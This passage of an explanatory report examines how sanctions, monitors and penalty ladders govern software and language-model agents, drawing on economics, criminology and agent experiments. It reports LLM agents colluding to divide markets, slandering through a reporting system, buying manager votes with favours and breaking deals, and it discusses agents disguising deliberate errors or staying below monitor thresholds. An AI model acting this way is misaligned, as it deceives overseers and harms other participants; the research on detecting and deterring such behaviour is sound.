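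The harshest scheme also removed an agent if the checker rejected one of its reports. This worked best in five of the twelve combinations of environment and bad agent, all with agents prompted towards abusing the reporting system. But it punished agents as severely for honest mistakes, or for the checker's errors, as for deliberate slander. In one of the other settings, it did worse than removing agents at random.

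A milder scheme gave each agent a reliability score, which determined how much its reports counted towards triggering a check. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones scored (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*). An agent could offset false reports with true ones under this formula, so Ye and Steinhardt made each further rejected report count for more. The first counted as *k* rejections, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k*, and so on. The table shows the effect with *k* = 3.

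| Reports | Equal weights | Every rejection counts three times | Escalating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 confirmed, 1 rejected | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 confirmed, 10 rejected | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 confirmed, 100 rejected | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Escalating weights penalize a single mistake as much as a fixed triple weight does, but they leave an agent that keeps making false reports with almost no influence. The escalating scheme separated good agents from bad ones better than equal weights in ten of the twelve settings. In the fishing game with specially trained bad agents, whose reports were mostly accurate, equal weights did much better.

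This is good evidence for treating repeated false reports more severely, but it does not isolate the effect of escalation, because the better scheme also weighted the first rejection more heavily. A version that escalated without this extra weight was not the best choice in any setting. The penalty only reduced the agent's influence as a reporter, so the result may not apply to ladders of fines and suspensions.

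### A ladder for colluding firms

*Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, tested a complete penalty ladder on language-model agents in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents, acting as firms, sold the same two products over many rounds. Each was told to maximise its long-run profit and could see the market's recent history, but could not talk to its rival. Earlier work had found that such agents often divide the market, with each firm specialising in a different product.

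The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no restrictions. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. The third used a "governance graph", a public file that listed the possible states of a firm, the permitted moves between them and the penalties. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair completed 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

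A program called the Oracle looked for signs of collusion in the public market data, such as firms changing their output in the same direction at once or each concentrating on one product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, moved firms through the graph:

| State | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Not needed |
| Warning | Public notice, no financial penalty | Expires after a set time |
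| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Sustained recovery, or credits earned by it |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A firm earned a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looked more competitive, and could spend it to lower its fine by one level. Firms could hold up to three credits, which expired over time. They could not get a fine lowered while one firm still dominated a product too heavily. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status, its rival's status, any fines and what it had to do to recover.

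Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion). The grade depended on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium without collusion.

| Average over 90 runs | No restrictions | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
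| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced the average collusion tier in all six pairings, and the effect is too large and consistent to be due to chance. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it (average tier 3.60) than without it (2.93).

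It is much less clear that the ladder itself was responsible. The firms received the notices and fines together, so they might have responded to the money, to the ongoing commentary on their behaviour, or to the advice to diversify across products. Sending the same notices without fines would have separated these explanations, and a comparison with a flat fine would have shown whether graduation helped. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the prominence of the fines and the timing of credits when choosing their settings, but did not publish those results.

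The enforcement record also looks more like correction than deterrence. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It imposed at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, with the first taking effect at about round five. Most firms therefore triggered the Oracle despite knowing from the notices that violations could bring fines or suspension, and many continued to do so after a warning. A calculating agent would also continue after a warning that carried no fine, but the firms may instead have been slow to understand what the Oracle counted as collusion.

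The Controller rarely used the top rung, suspension. It suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 other requests because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms also earned only 30 credits, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well credits work as a way back.

Setting the fine as a share of profit adjusts it to each firm's earnings but also limits it. In the compute pool, even a fine of 100% would take only the 15 credits that a violator earns in the round. That would deter violations only if the monitor caught at least two-thirds of them. Market division is easier to detect because it leaves public traces round after round. But the outcome measure is open to doubt because the Oracle monitored the same kinds of concentration and specialisation that determined the tier. Firms could have learned to stay below its thresholds while still keeping prices high. Total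 profit fell by 16%, but some of that drop may have come from the fines rather than from lower prices.

### Faulty agents and quarantine

Johnson's ladder for a shared knowledge base starts with warnings, followed by rate limits, suspension of privileges, and finally a ban. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system carry more weight than bad content, which carries little. An agent moves up a rung only if it commits enough violations within 50 rounds, so an occasional error does not increase the penalty. Agents and their owners can check their status at any time. At higher rungs, the platform notifies the owner, who can pause and repair the agent.

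The quarantine described earlier is separate from the main steps of this ladder. Johnson proposes to identify faulty agents by the pattern of their errors. Random votes, duplicate submissions and badly formatted entries suggest a fault, whereas errors that vary systematically with the quality of the entries suggest intent. An owner can also report a fault and start the quarantine directly. Since quarantine does not count towards heavier penalties, a hostile agent has a reason to make its errors look random. The time limit and the quarantined agent's lack of influence reduce this risk.

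In the compute pool, the equivalent of quarantine would be a temporary hard cap on an agent's processors. This would contain a faulty agent, but a calculating agent would much rather claim a fault and accept the cap than pay a fine of 40 credits. The operator would need to require evidence of the fault or limit how often an owner could claim one.

Johnson simulated 100 agents, a tenth of them faulty, for 500 rounds, and ran each of two scenarios 30 times. No agent in any run reached the ladder's first rung, and switching the ladder off left every published result unchanged. Johnson suggests that low reputations may have deprived bad agents of influence before they accumulated enough violations, or that the thresholds were too lenient. The paper nevertheless reports that 3.3% of honest and faulty agents in the milder scenario received sanctions at the second level or above. It gives the same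 figure with sanctions switched off, so the figure cannot measure the ladder's effect.

### Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid

The criminologist John Braithwaite argues for escalating responses to offences by people and companies. His *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (2018) describes a pyramid with dialogue and repair of the harm at its base, increasingly punitive measures above, and incapacitation, such as prison, at the top. The authority starts at the base even for serious offences, with exceptions such as a violent offender who vows to kill the victim. It moves up only when milder measures fail, and moves back down once the offender reforms. Johnson's ladder, by contrast, moves agents up faster for graver violations.

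Braithwaite argues, in part, that people are more likely to see a heavy penalty as fair, and the law as legitimate, if the authority has tried persuasion first. He adds that threats can crowd out a person's own reasons for obeying. Neither argument applies to an agent that only maximises its balance, though both may apply to its owner.

Another argument for penalty ladders is that they conserve enforcement capacity. An authority that tries to punish everyone spreads its penalties thinly, and offenders learn that they have little to fear. If it is certain to escalate against anyone who refuses to reform, most offenders will comply while penalties are still mild, and it can keep its resources for the rest. Braithwaite calls this a paradox of the pyramid, because an authority more firmly committed to escalating has to do so less often.

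The calculating agent's behavior in the pool confirms only half of this. The operator was fully committed to escalating, and the agent never reached the 40-credit fine or expulsion. But it still committed eight violations because the lower penalties were too small to deter it.

Even at the base of Braithwaite's pyramid, however, offenders must make amends. He expects a child who steals from a shop to return the goods and apologise, and an offender to agree to compensate victims or do community service. Penalties can escalate for those who refuse as well as for those who offend again. The pool's operator could copy this by offering a violator a choice between paying 41 credits and being expelled, which would cost the violator 45. The agent would pay, and the expected cost of 10.25 credits would deter the first violation. The operator would keep a productive member and expel only agents that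 refused or could not pay. Payment in instalments would be risky, because an agent that owed its earnings for the next 23 rounds would have little to lose by breaking the norm again.

Like Nagin, Braithwaite gives detection priority over severity, and he thinks authorities should respond to every offence they detect, however mildly. He describes young offenders who learn that nothing much happens after their first few offences, and then receive a harsh sentence that seems arbitrary. A penalty ladder in software can produce the same effect if it counts violations silently and suspends the agent when the total reaches a threshold. The agent's owner would have had no chance to correct a fault before the suspension.

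The evidence for the pyramid has some of the same gaps as the governance-graph experiment. Braithwaite cites a programme against illegal profit-shifting by multinational companies, which he says raised an extra billion dollars in tax for each million spent. He acknowledges that when a company finally pays, an evaluator cannot tell whether the last step or the whole sequence persuaded it. Software operators are better placed to find out, because they can run copies of the same agent under ladders that differ in only one step.

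## Who imposes the sanction and who pays for it

In the compute pool, the operator watches the agents, applies the penalties and bears the expense. Other systems leave some of this work to appointed enforcers, such as the detectives in the Japanese villages, or to the members themselves. In peer punishment, one participant gives up some of its own resources to penalize another.

### Authorities, appointed enforcers and peers

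| | Central authority | Appointed enforcers | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Everything the platform logs, but little about motives | Whatever they inspect | What happens to them or near them, sometimes including the reason |
| Cost | Checks and appeals, usually paid for by fees on all members | Wages, plus the cost of supervising them | No wages, but each punisher bears its own costs |
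| Speed | Immediate if a program reads the logs, slow if people review cases | Depends on the inspection schedule | Immediate for a witness |
| Typical abuse | Fining for revenue | Bribes, favouritism and neglect | Revenge, slander and collusion |

An authority can make everybody contribute to the cost of enforcement. The pool's operator spends 0.5 credits per agent per round on checks. It can recover this by charging each agent a tenth of what an honest agent earns, and it can refuse entry to agents that don't pay.

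Peers may notice a violation without monitoring for it, because it slows their own jobs, but they find it hard to agree on the size of the penalty. If a violation warrants a penalty of about 40 credits and nine witnesses each take 40, the violator loses 360. If each witness leaves the matter to the others, it loses nothing. A central record avoids this by counting each violation once. Many systems therefore separate reporting from punishment. In Ethereum, for example, validators can report offences, but the protocol determines the penalty.

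### Second-order free-riding

Second-order free-riding occurs when an agent benefits from the order that sanctions produce but leaves the burden of imposing them to others.

Suppose the pool has ten agents, and each violation costs the other nine a total of 6 credits, or 0.67 each. Any of the nine can pay 2 credits to penalise a violator, which then complies for the next two rounds. The penalty saves the nine agents 10.3 credits in present value, five times what it costs. But no self-interested agent will punish, because its own share of the saving is only 1.14 credits. It would lose 0.86 credits by acting, while the other eight would gain 1.14 each without paying.

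If the penalty reformed the violator permanently, each of the nine would save 6 credits, so any one of them would gain by paying 2 to punish alone. Each would still prefer somebody else to pay. If they have one chance to act, cannot coordinate and are all equally likely to punish, then in equilibrium each punishes with a probability of about 13%, and the violator escapes 29% of the time.

One solution is for members to pay in advance into a fund that hires an enforcer. Members can free-ride on the fund too. When experimenters tested such a scheme with people, it took hold only if it also punished those who had not paid in. The pool's compulsory fee solves the same problem by regimentation.

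An authority can also subsidise peers who punish. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, modelled a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with four strategies: plain cooperators, defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, and cooperators who reward other cooperators. If punishing a defector costs ε and a share *y* of the population defects, a punisher's average payoff is

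payoff of a plain cooperator − ε*y*.

Punishers therefore do worse than plain cooperators as long as there is anyone to punish. They do better than plain cooperators if they receive a bonus of more than ε*y* per encounter. With ε = 2 and a tenth of the population defecting (*y* = 0.1), a bonus of 0.2 exactly offsets the disadvantage.

In their model, paying agents that punished or rewarded their peers substantially raised both cooperation and welfare, while paying agents that only cooperated had little effect. Cooperation fell when the authority instead penalised the peer enforcers, as a state might penalise vigilantes. Peer punishment raised cooperation the most, but peer rewards were better for total welfare, because punishment lowers both sides' payoffs and benefits neither directly. The model assumes that the authority knows which strategy each agent follows. A real platform would see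 only agents' claims that they had punished somebody, so it would have to confirm the violation before paying to avoid funding needless punishment.

### Axelrod's metanorms

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed another solution, the metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators. A metanorm also avoids an endless series of supervisors, because the same agents supervise one another.

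Axelrod tested the idea on 20 simulated agents, as Galan and Izquierdo (2005) describe in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Before each opportunity to defect, the program draws a random probability *s* that each other agent will see the defection. An agent defects if its "boldness" is greater than *s*, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its "vengefulness". The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After four rounds, the most successful agents each leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none, and small random mutations occur.

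Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, with mixed results, and concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Vengeful agents lose points by punishing defectors, while everybody benefits, so they leave fewer copies of themselves. Bold agents can then defect with little risk of punishment. He then added a metanorm, which let an agent also give up 2 points to take 9 from anyone it saw failing to punish a defector. With this change, the norm took hold in all five runs.

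Galan and Izquierdo repeated the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was nearly always in force after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

Suppose all the agents are fully vengeful and one of them sees a defection. If it punishes the defector, it loses 2 points. If it does nothing, each of the 18 other potential witnesses notices with probability *s* and takes 9 points from it, for an expected loss of 162*s*. Punishing therefore loses fewer points only if *s* is above 1.2%. But in a population this vengeful, agents defect only when *s* is below about 2.4%, so some of the remaining defections are too well hidden to be worth punishing. If boldness drifts a little lower, most of them are. Forgiving agents then do better than vengeful ones, vengefulness declines, and boldness returns. When nobody defects, vengeful agents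 lose no points by being vengeful, so vengefulness can change at random until it is too low to stop the next defector.

The result also depends on extreme penalties. An agent can gain 3 points from defecting in a round, but it can lose up to 171 for defecting and 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten the points that the second kind of punishment takes from both the punisher and the punished. They thought this was more realistic because people seldom scold a colleague for not scolding a latecomer. An agent that doesn't punish then expects to lose only 16.2*s* points, so it does better by punishing only if *s* is above 12%. With this change, the norm collapsed quickly. Lowering the mutation rate or changing how agents were chosen for copying also made it collapse sooner.

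Oddly, raising the reward for defection from 3 points to 10 made the norm much more stable. More agents then defected where others could see them, and agents who failed to punish them were more likely to be caught. An operator that relies on metanorms might therefore stage occasional violations to check whether its enforcers respond.

In Axelrod's model, a single trait determined how readily each agent punished both defectors and agents that failed to punish defectors. Galan and Izquierdo, who replicated the model, doubt that the norm could last without this link, because agents could then punish defectors while leaving others to punish the non-punishers. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supported Axelrod's results and found no need for the link. The operator of a software platform could build the link into agents it programs itself, but not into agents that outsiders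 bring in.

### Peer punishment among people

People often punish even when they gain nothing by it. In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; journal version 2000), each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per period. Every token a member put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all contributed everything, each earned 32. A member who kept all 20 tokens while the others contributed theirs earned 44.

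In one condition, members could then assign punishment points to one another. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the period. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten to the same target cost 30. If each of the three contributors assigned one point to the free rider, his earnings dropped from 44 tokens to 30.8, and he would have earned more by contributing.

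In some sessions the experimenters reshuffled the groups every period, so a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting if the target reformed. Purely selfish players would never pay to punish, so the threat of punishment would be empty. But participants did punish, and they punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the group's average. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the last period. With it, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment. When groups stayed together and could punish, 82.5% of members contributed everything in the last period. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders, which makes the threat credible.

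Higher contributions do not always leave a group better off, because punishment uses up resources. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* tested peer punishment in a game where each generation's choices affected later ones. Punishment helped sustain more generations, but it cost so much that average earnings did not differ significantly from those without it.

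Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) asked whether people would choose to live under such a system. In each of 30 rounds, 12 participants chose between a group with sanctions and one without. They then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Everyone received another 20 tokens, and members of the sanctioning group could spend theirs to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the target one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

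Many participants initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the last round 92.9% had chosen the group with sanctions. Its members then contributed 19.3 tokens on average and earned 51.4, close to the maximum of 52. Those in the group without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of the laboratories, the results met all the study's criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 63.9% of participants chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw that group did not earn significantly more than the group without sanctions.

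The cost of punishment accounts for much of this. Members of Oxford's sanctioning group contributed 14.4 tokens on average, which would have earned them 48.6 if nobody had punished anyone, but they earned 42.6. Rewards only move tokens from one member to another, so punishment must have consumed about 6 tokens per person in the last round. The same calculation gives 5 tokens in Warsaw and less than 2 in Zurich, where almost everyone contributed everything, leaving little to punish. The benefits of peer punishment exceed its costs only once the threat has made most punishment unnecessary.

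People also punish those who contribute more than they do, which economists call antisocial punishment. Students in 16 cities around the world played a game much like Fehr and Gächter's, and in some cities they punished high contributors about as much as free riders. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 of 20 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where people were more tolerant of offences such as tax evasion and where the rule of law was weaker. Some of it was probably revenge by people who had been punished earlier and suspected high contributors of punishing them.

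Antisocial punishment weakens deterrence in the same way as a monitor's mistaken penalties against compliant agents. Requiring proof of a violation before a peer can punish would prevent antisocial punishment, though somebody would have to check the proof.

### Agents that choose their own sanctions

Researchers have also built software agents that decide for themselves how to respond to a violation. *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro and colleagues, 2011) uses the distinction described earlier between a loss alone and a loss with a signal that a norm exists, and calls only the second a "sanction". Its agents can also adjust the size of a penalty to the situation, so they don't keep paying for heavy penalties once mild ones are enough.

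In their simulations, penalties with a signal secured cooperation more effectively and at lower cost than losses alone, and helped the population cope with sudden changes. In the pool, if an agent values respecting a recognised norm as much as 4 credits, the deterrence condition becomes *pF* + 4 ≥ 10, and the smallest sufficient fine falls from 40 credits to 24. Deterring a calculating agent, which puts no value on the norm, would still take a fine of 40 credits.

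Gavel, a framework that de Lima, Nardin and Sichman published in 2019, lets an agent weigh the circumstances and choose from several kinds of sanction. In the public goods game used to test it, agents could combine material sanctions, which reduce the target's payoff, with reputational ones, which influence how others treat the target.

An agent that can choose between sanctions can impose a reputational one on a violator that has no money but plans to stay, and a material one on a violator that is about to leave, so it wastes less on penalties that have no effect. The drawback is that the penalty becomes harder to predict, as John and Joseph's different responses to Mary illustrated.

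### Language models in the public goods game

A language-model agent does not need a programmed rule for punishing, so whether it will punish at all is an open question. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven identical agents play 15 rounds of the game that Gürerk and colleagues had designed. The agents saw what others had done but could not communicate, and the prompts gave them no goal. The models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since replaced them.

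| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
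| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The four conventional models contributed more than the reasoning models (the o1 and o3-mini versions). Some o1-mini agents wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. Each average covers five runs, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which each cover only one.

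The Llama agents did punish, but their ratio is low because they also handed out a great many rewards. With an average contribution of 18.7 tokens, they would have earned 51.2 per round if nobody had punished, but they earned 46.8. Each token spent on punishment also takes three from the target, so four are lost, and the gap corresponds to about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round, close to the figure for people in Warsaw's last round. GPT-4o hardly punished at all, even though its agents kept almost a third of their tokens.

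At high effort, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards, and earned less than the 40 tokens that agents would get if nobody contributed or punished. Willingness to punish therefore doesn't guarantee a good result.

Language models can carry out punishment reliably when their instructions call for it. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) assigned strategies to eight Llama-3-70B agents. The agents dined in groups of four and split the bill, so each was tempted to order the expensive dish. "Cooperator-punishers" ordered the cheap dish and punished those who did not. "Moralists" also punished anyone who failed to punish, as Axelrod's metanorm requires. "Easy-going cooperators" never punished, and "reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive dish until somebody punished them. After each meal, agents could copy the strategy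 of a more successful agent.

The agents chose and punished as their strategies required. But when the prompt did not specify how much the punisher and the target each lost, the penalties the model estimated were apparently too low to deter anyone, and the reluctant cooperators took over. When the prompt set the target's loss at three or six times the punisher's, the reluctant cooperators died out. This preliminary evidence, from six simulations of ten meals each, suggests that an operator should set the size of penalties even if agents decide whom to punish.

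### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) examined whether language-model agents would include punishment in rules they made themselves. Groups of six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B played one of three games: gathering resources on a grid, trading, or a public goods game. In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round and could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Some groups started without rules, then proposed and voted on amendments every ten rounds. Other groups received a fixed set of rules from an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly generated and revised candidate rules and kept those that scored best in simulations.

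None of the 30 groups that deliberated proposed that members pay to punish one another. Their rules set minimum contributions or called for fairness. One mentioned a 5% penalty for contributing too little, but this was not peer punishment. The automated search produced a blunter rule for the public goods game: contribute all 10 tokens, and spend 1 token to punish anyone who contributes less.

Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to legislate penalties against its own members, but the experiment does not test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that agents risked their own survival by spending tokens on punishment, because the program removed the poorest player in the public goods game every ten rounds. Only ten of the 30 groups played that game, and all used the same model.

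The rule the search produced worked well in the conditions it was designed for. Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier, the number by which the game multiplies contributions before sharing them out. Their score combines productivity, survival and harm, and cannot exceed about 0.60.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules from deliberation | Rule from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
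| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, ten contributed tokens shrink to 7.5. An agent in a group where everyone obeys the rule therefore loses 2.5 tokens a round, and the rule requires the others to punish it if it stops contributing. The search's rule went from best to worst, while the deliberating agents, who knew the multiplier, adopted rules that suited it better. The comparison understates what the search can do, since an operator could run it again after conditions changed. But the operator would first have to notice the change, and a monitor that counts only violations would record high compliance with a harmful norm as success.

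### Language models as managers

Appointing one agent to punish avoids second-order free-riding among the rest, but the appointee may neglect or abuse the job. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) made one agent in each group of five the manager. The manager saw what everyone had contributed to a public goods game and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on rewards gave its target three. The agents ran on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, and were each told to maximise their own earnings.

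Agents running on Grok contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish, but the agents with a manager could also send one another messages, and those in the 16% condition could not. In a separate test with messages and no manager, agents running on Grok contributed in 95% of cases. For agents running on Qwen Plus, the rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76% with a manager, and to 62% with messages alone.

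Groups that mixed different models provide better evidence, because their agents could communicate with or without a manager. When Seyedin and colleagues removed the manager, cooperation fell by between 9 and 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the one without it. Managers seldom had to act on the threat of punishment. In six tests where a manager of one model supervised four agents of another, the managers recorded no punishments or rewards, yet at least 91% of decisions were cooperative. Each condition had only two to five trials, and the results don't include measures of variation, so small differences mean little.

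Paying the manager led more models to seek the job by privately offering other agents favours for votes. When the elected manager was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen did this. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 agent-rounds. GPT-4o made no such offers in either case. Agents kept only 18% of the deals whose outcome Seyedin and colleagues could trace.

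The manager received a salary for holding the office, whether or not it punished anyone, and paid for every punishment out of its own earnings. A manager that only maximised its income would campaign hard and then enforce as little as it could without losing the next vote. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok also broke slightly more of their promises about contributions when targets could not tell who had punished them.

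Elections did little to hold managers to account. Groups of identical models kept their first elected manager in all 27 later votes, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only four of 48. The challengers usually split the opposing vote, so the incumbent won without a majority. An operator could instead limit managers' terms and pay them for each violation that a separate check confirms. Managers would then have a reason to enforce the norm but not to invent offences.

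## Agents that learn by trial, imitation or rules of thumb

A fine of at least *g* / *p* deters an agent that knows *g* and *p* and calculates with them, but many programs do not make this calculation. A learner relies on the payoffs it has received, an imitator on the payoffs it sees others receive, and a rule-following agent on priorities its designer fixed in advance. Announcing a heavier fine does not affect a simple learner until it has paid one.

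### How a fine enters a learner's estimates

Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the agent revises that estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (*r* + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)).

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the situation it is now in, and the maximum is its estimate for the best action there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by trying another. A fine enters the formula only by lowering *r* in a round when the agent pays it.

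Suppose a Q-learner with learning rate α = 0.1 joins the compute pool. Every round presents the same situation, so we can leave out the future term, which favours neither action. The agent starts by rating both actions at 5 credits, and in one round out of 20 it tries the action it rates lower. The operator can either detect violations with probability 0.25 and fine violators 48 credits, or detect them with probability 0.01 and fine violators 1,200 credits. Both policies cost a violator 12 credits on average, which reduces the value of a violation to 3 credits, so a risk-neutral calculating agent complies under either.

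Each unpunished violation moves the agent's estimate of the payoff from violating a tenth of the way towards 15 credits, so after three it stands at 7.7. If the monitor catches the fourth and the agent pays 48 credits, the estimate drops to 3.6 and the agent starts to comply. Under the other policy, the agent is first fined on its 100th violation, on average.

| | Fine of 48, *p* = 0.25 | Fine of 1,200, *p* = 0.01 |
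|---|---|---|
| Average number of violations up to the first fine | 4 | 100 |
| Learners still unfined after 20 violations | 0.3% | 82% |
| Estimate for violating after a first fine at the average time | 3.6 | −105 |
| Unpunished violations that bring the estimate back above 5 | 2 | 24 |
| Long-run share of rounds with a violation | About 8% | About 19% |

Exploration alone would produce violations in 5% of rounds. Under the rare fine, the learner violates far more often because it alternates between mostly complying and mostly violating. After paying 1,200 credits, it needs 24 unpunished violations, spread over about 480 rounds, to rate violating above complying again. It then exceeds its quota almost constantly until the monitor next catches it. Becker's combination of rare checks and huge penalties therefore works badly for learners, even if they can pay.

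### Delayed penalties and credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of identifying which earlier action caused a reward or a loss. The learner in the pool attributes each result to its most recent action. If the 48-credit fine arrives ten rounds late, an agent that has recently switched from violating to complying still owes about two and a half fines for the previous ten rounds. The first of these lowers its estimate for complying from 5 credits to 0.2, which may send it back to violating. With a calculating agent, the operator could offset the delay by raising the fine, but with this learner a larger fine would lower the estimate for complying even further.

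A suspension is hard to learn from because the losses build up over later rounds. Suppose the agent initially rates both active membership and suspension at 50 credits. Its first suspension does not lower its estimate of the value of violating, because the formula still uses 50 as the value of being suspended. After 21 rounds without earnings, the agent rates suspension at about 41 credits. It therefore counts a second suspension as a loss of about 8 credits, whereas a calculating agent would have counted 40 from the start.

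For agents in training, Idowu and colleagues suggest "lookback windows", which penalize the recent actions that contributed to a violation as well as the latest one. Only the owner can build this into the agent, but the operator can help by stating which round each fine refers to.

### Exploration and over-deterrence

A learner that has settled on compliance still exceeds its quota in one round out of 20 as it explores, and the monitor records a quarter of these violations. If the operator expels agents at the first recorded violation, it loses 72% of such learners within 100 rounds. An expelled agent can no longer apply what it has learnt. An owner could switch off exploration before an agent joins, but the agent would then be slower to discover rule changes.

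Large penalties can also discourage harmless behaviour. If the operator abolished the quota just after the learner paid 1,200 credits, the learner would still leave spare processors idle for about 480 rounds. A wrongful fine can instead push an honest agent into violations, because it lowers the agent's estimate for complying. Agents built on neural networks also apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy penalties for coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately.

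Too little exploration can also prevent agents from learning to comply, since an agent has to try compliance to discover that it is worthwhile. *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 200 × 200 grid of agents that learned with neural networks. Each agent played a public goods game in five overlapping groups of five. When contributions were multiplied by 5, so that each agent got back exactly what it put in from its own contribution, agents with moderate exploration all came to contribute, while agents with very little exploration all became free riders.

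Yang and colleagues then fined each free rider in proportion to its number of contributing neighbours. At a strength of 0.5, a free rider with four contributing neighbours was fined 2 points, and one with none was not fined. Cooperation spread quickly even at low multipliers. This penalty is heaviest where compliance is already common, the reverse of Ethereum's slashing formula. With a multiplier of 4, an agent loses 1 point in total by contributing, so the fine outweighs that loss only if at least three neighbours contribute, which makes the penalty better at protecting an established norm than at starting one.

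### Penalties for price-setting programs

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) made an early proposal to put a penalty directly into the Q-learning formula. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, they simulated two platforms that repeatedly set prices for buyers and sellers. They measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive level of profit and 1 is the cartel level. Collusion exceeded 0.7 in markets where users strongly valued having other users on the same platform.

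The penalty was a coefficient ρ times the amount by which a platform's price exceeded the two platforms' average, summed over buyers and sellers. Collusion fell to about 0.3, its level in markets without these network effects, when ρ was 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in another. Some larger penalties pushed it below zero, so the platforms earned less than under normal competition.

This penalty suits learners because it is immediate and certain. However, two platforms that charge the same high price pay nothing. The penalty probably works by making it costly for either platform to raise its price first. Chica and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would have to enforce it, because no platform would add such a term voluntarily.

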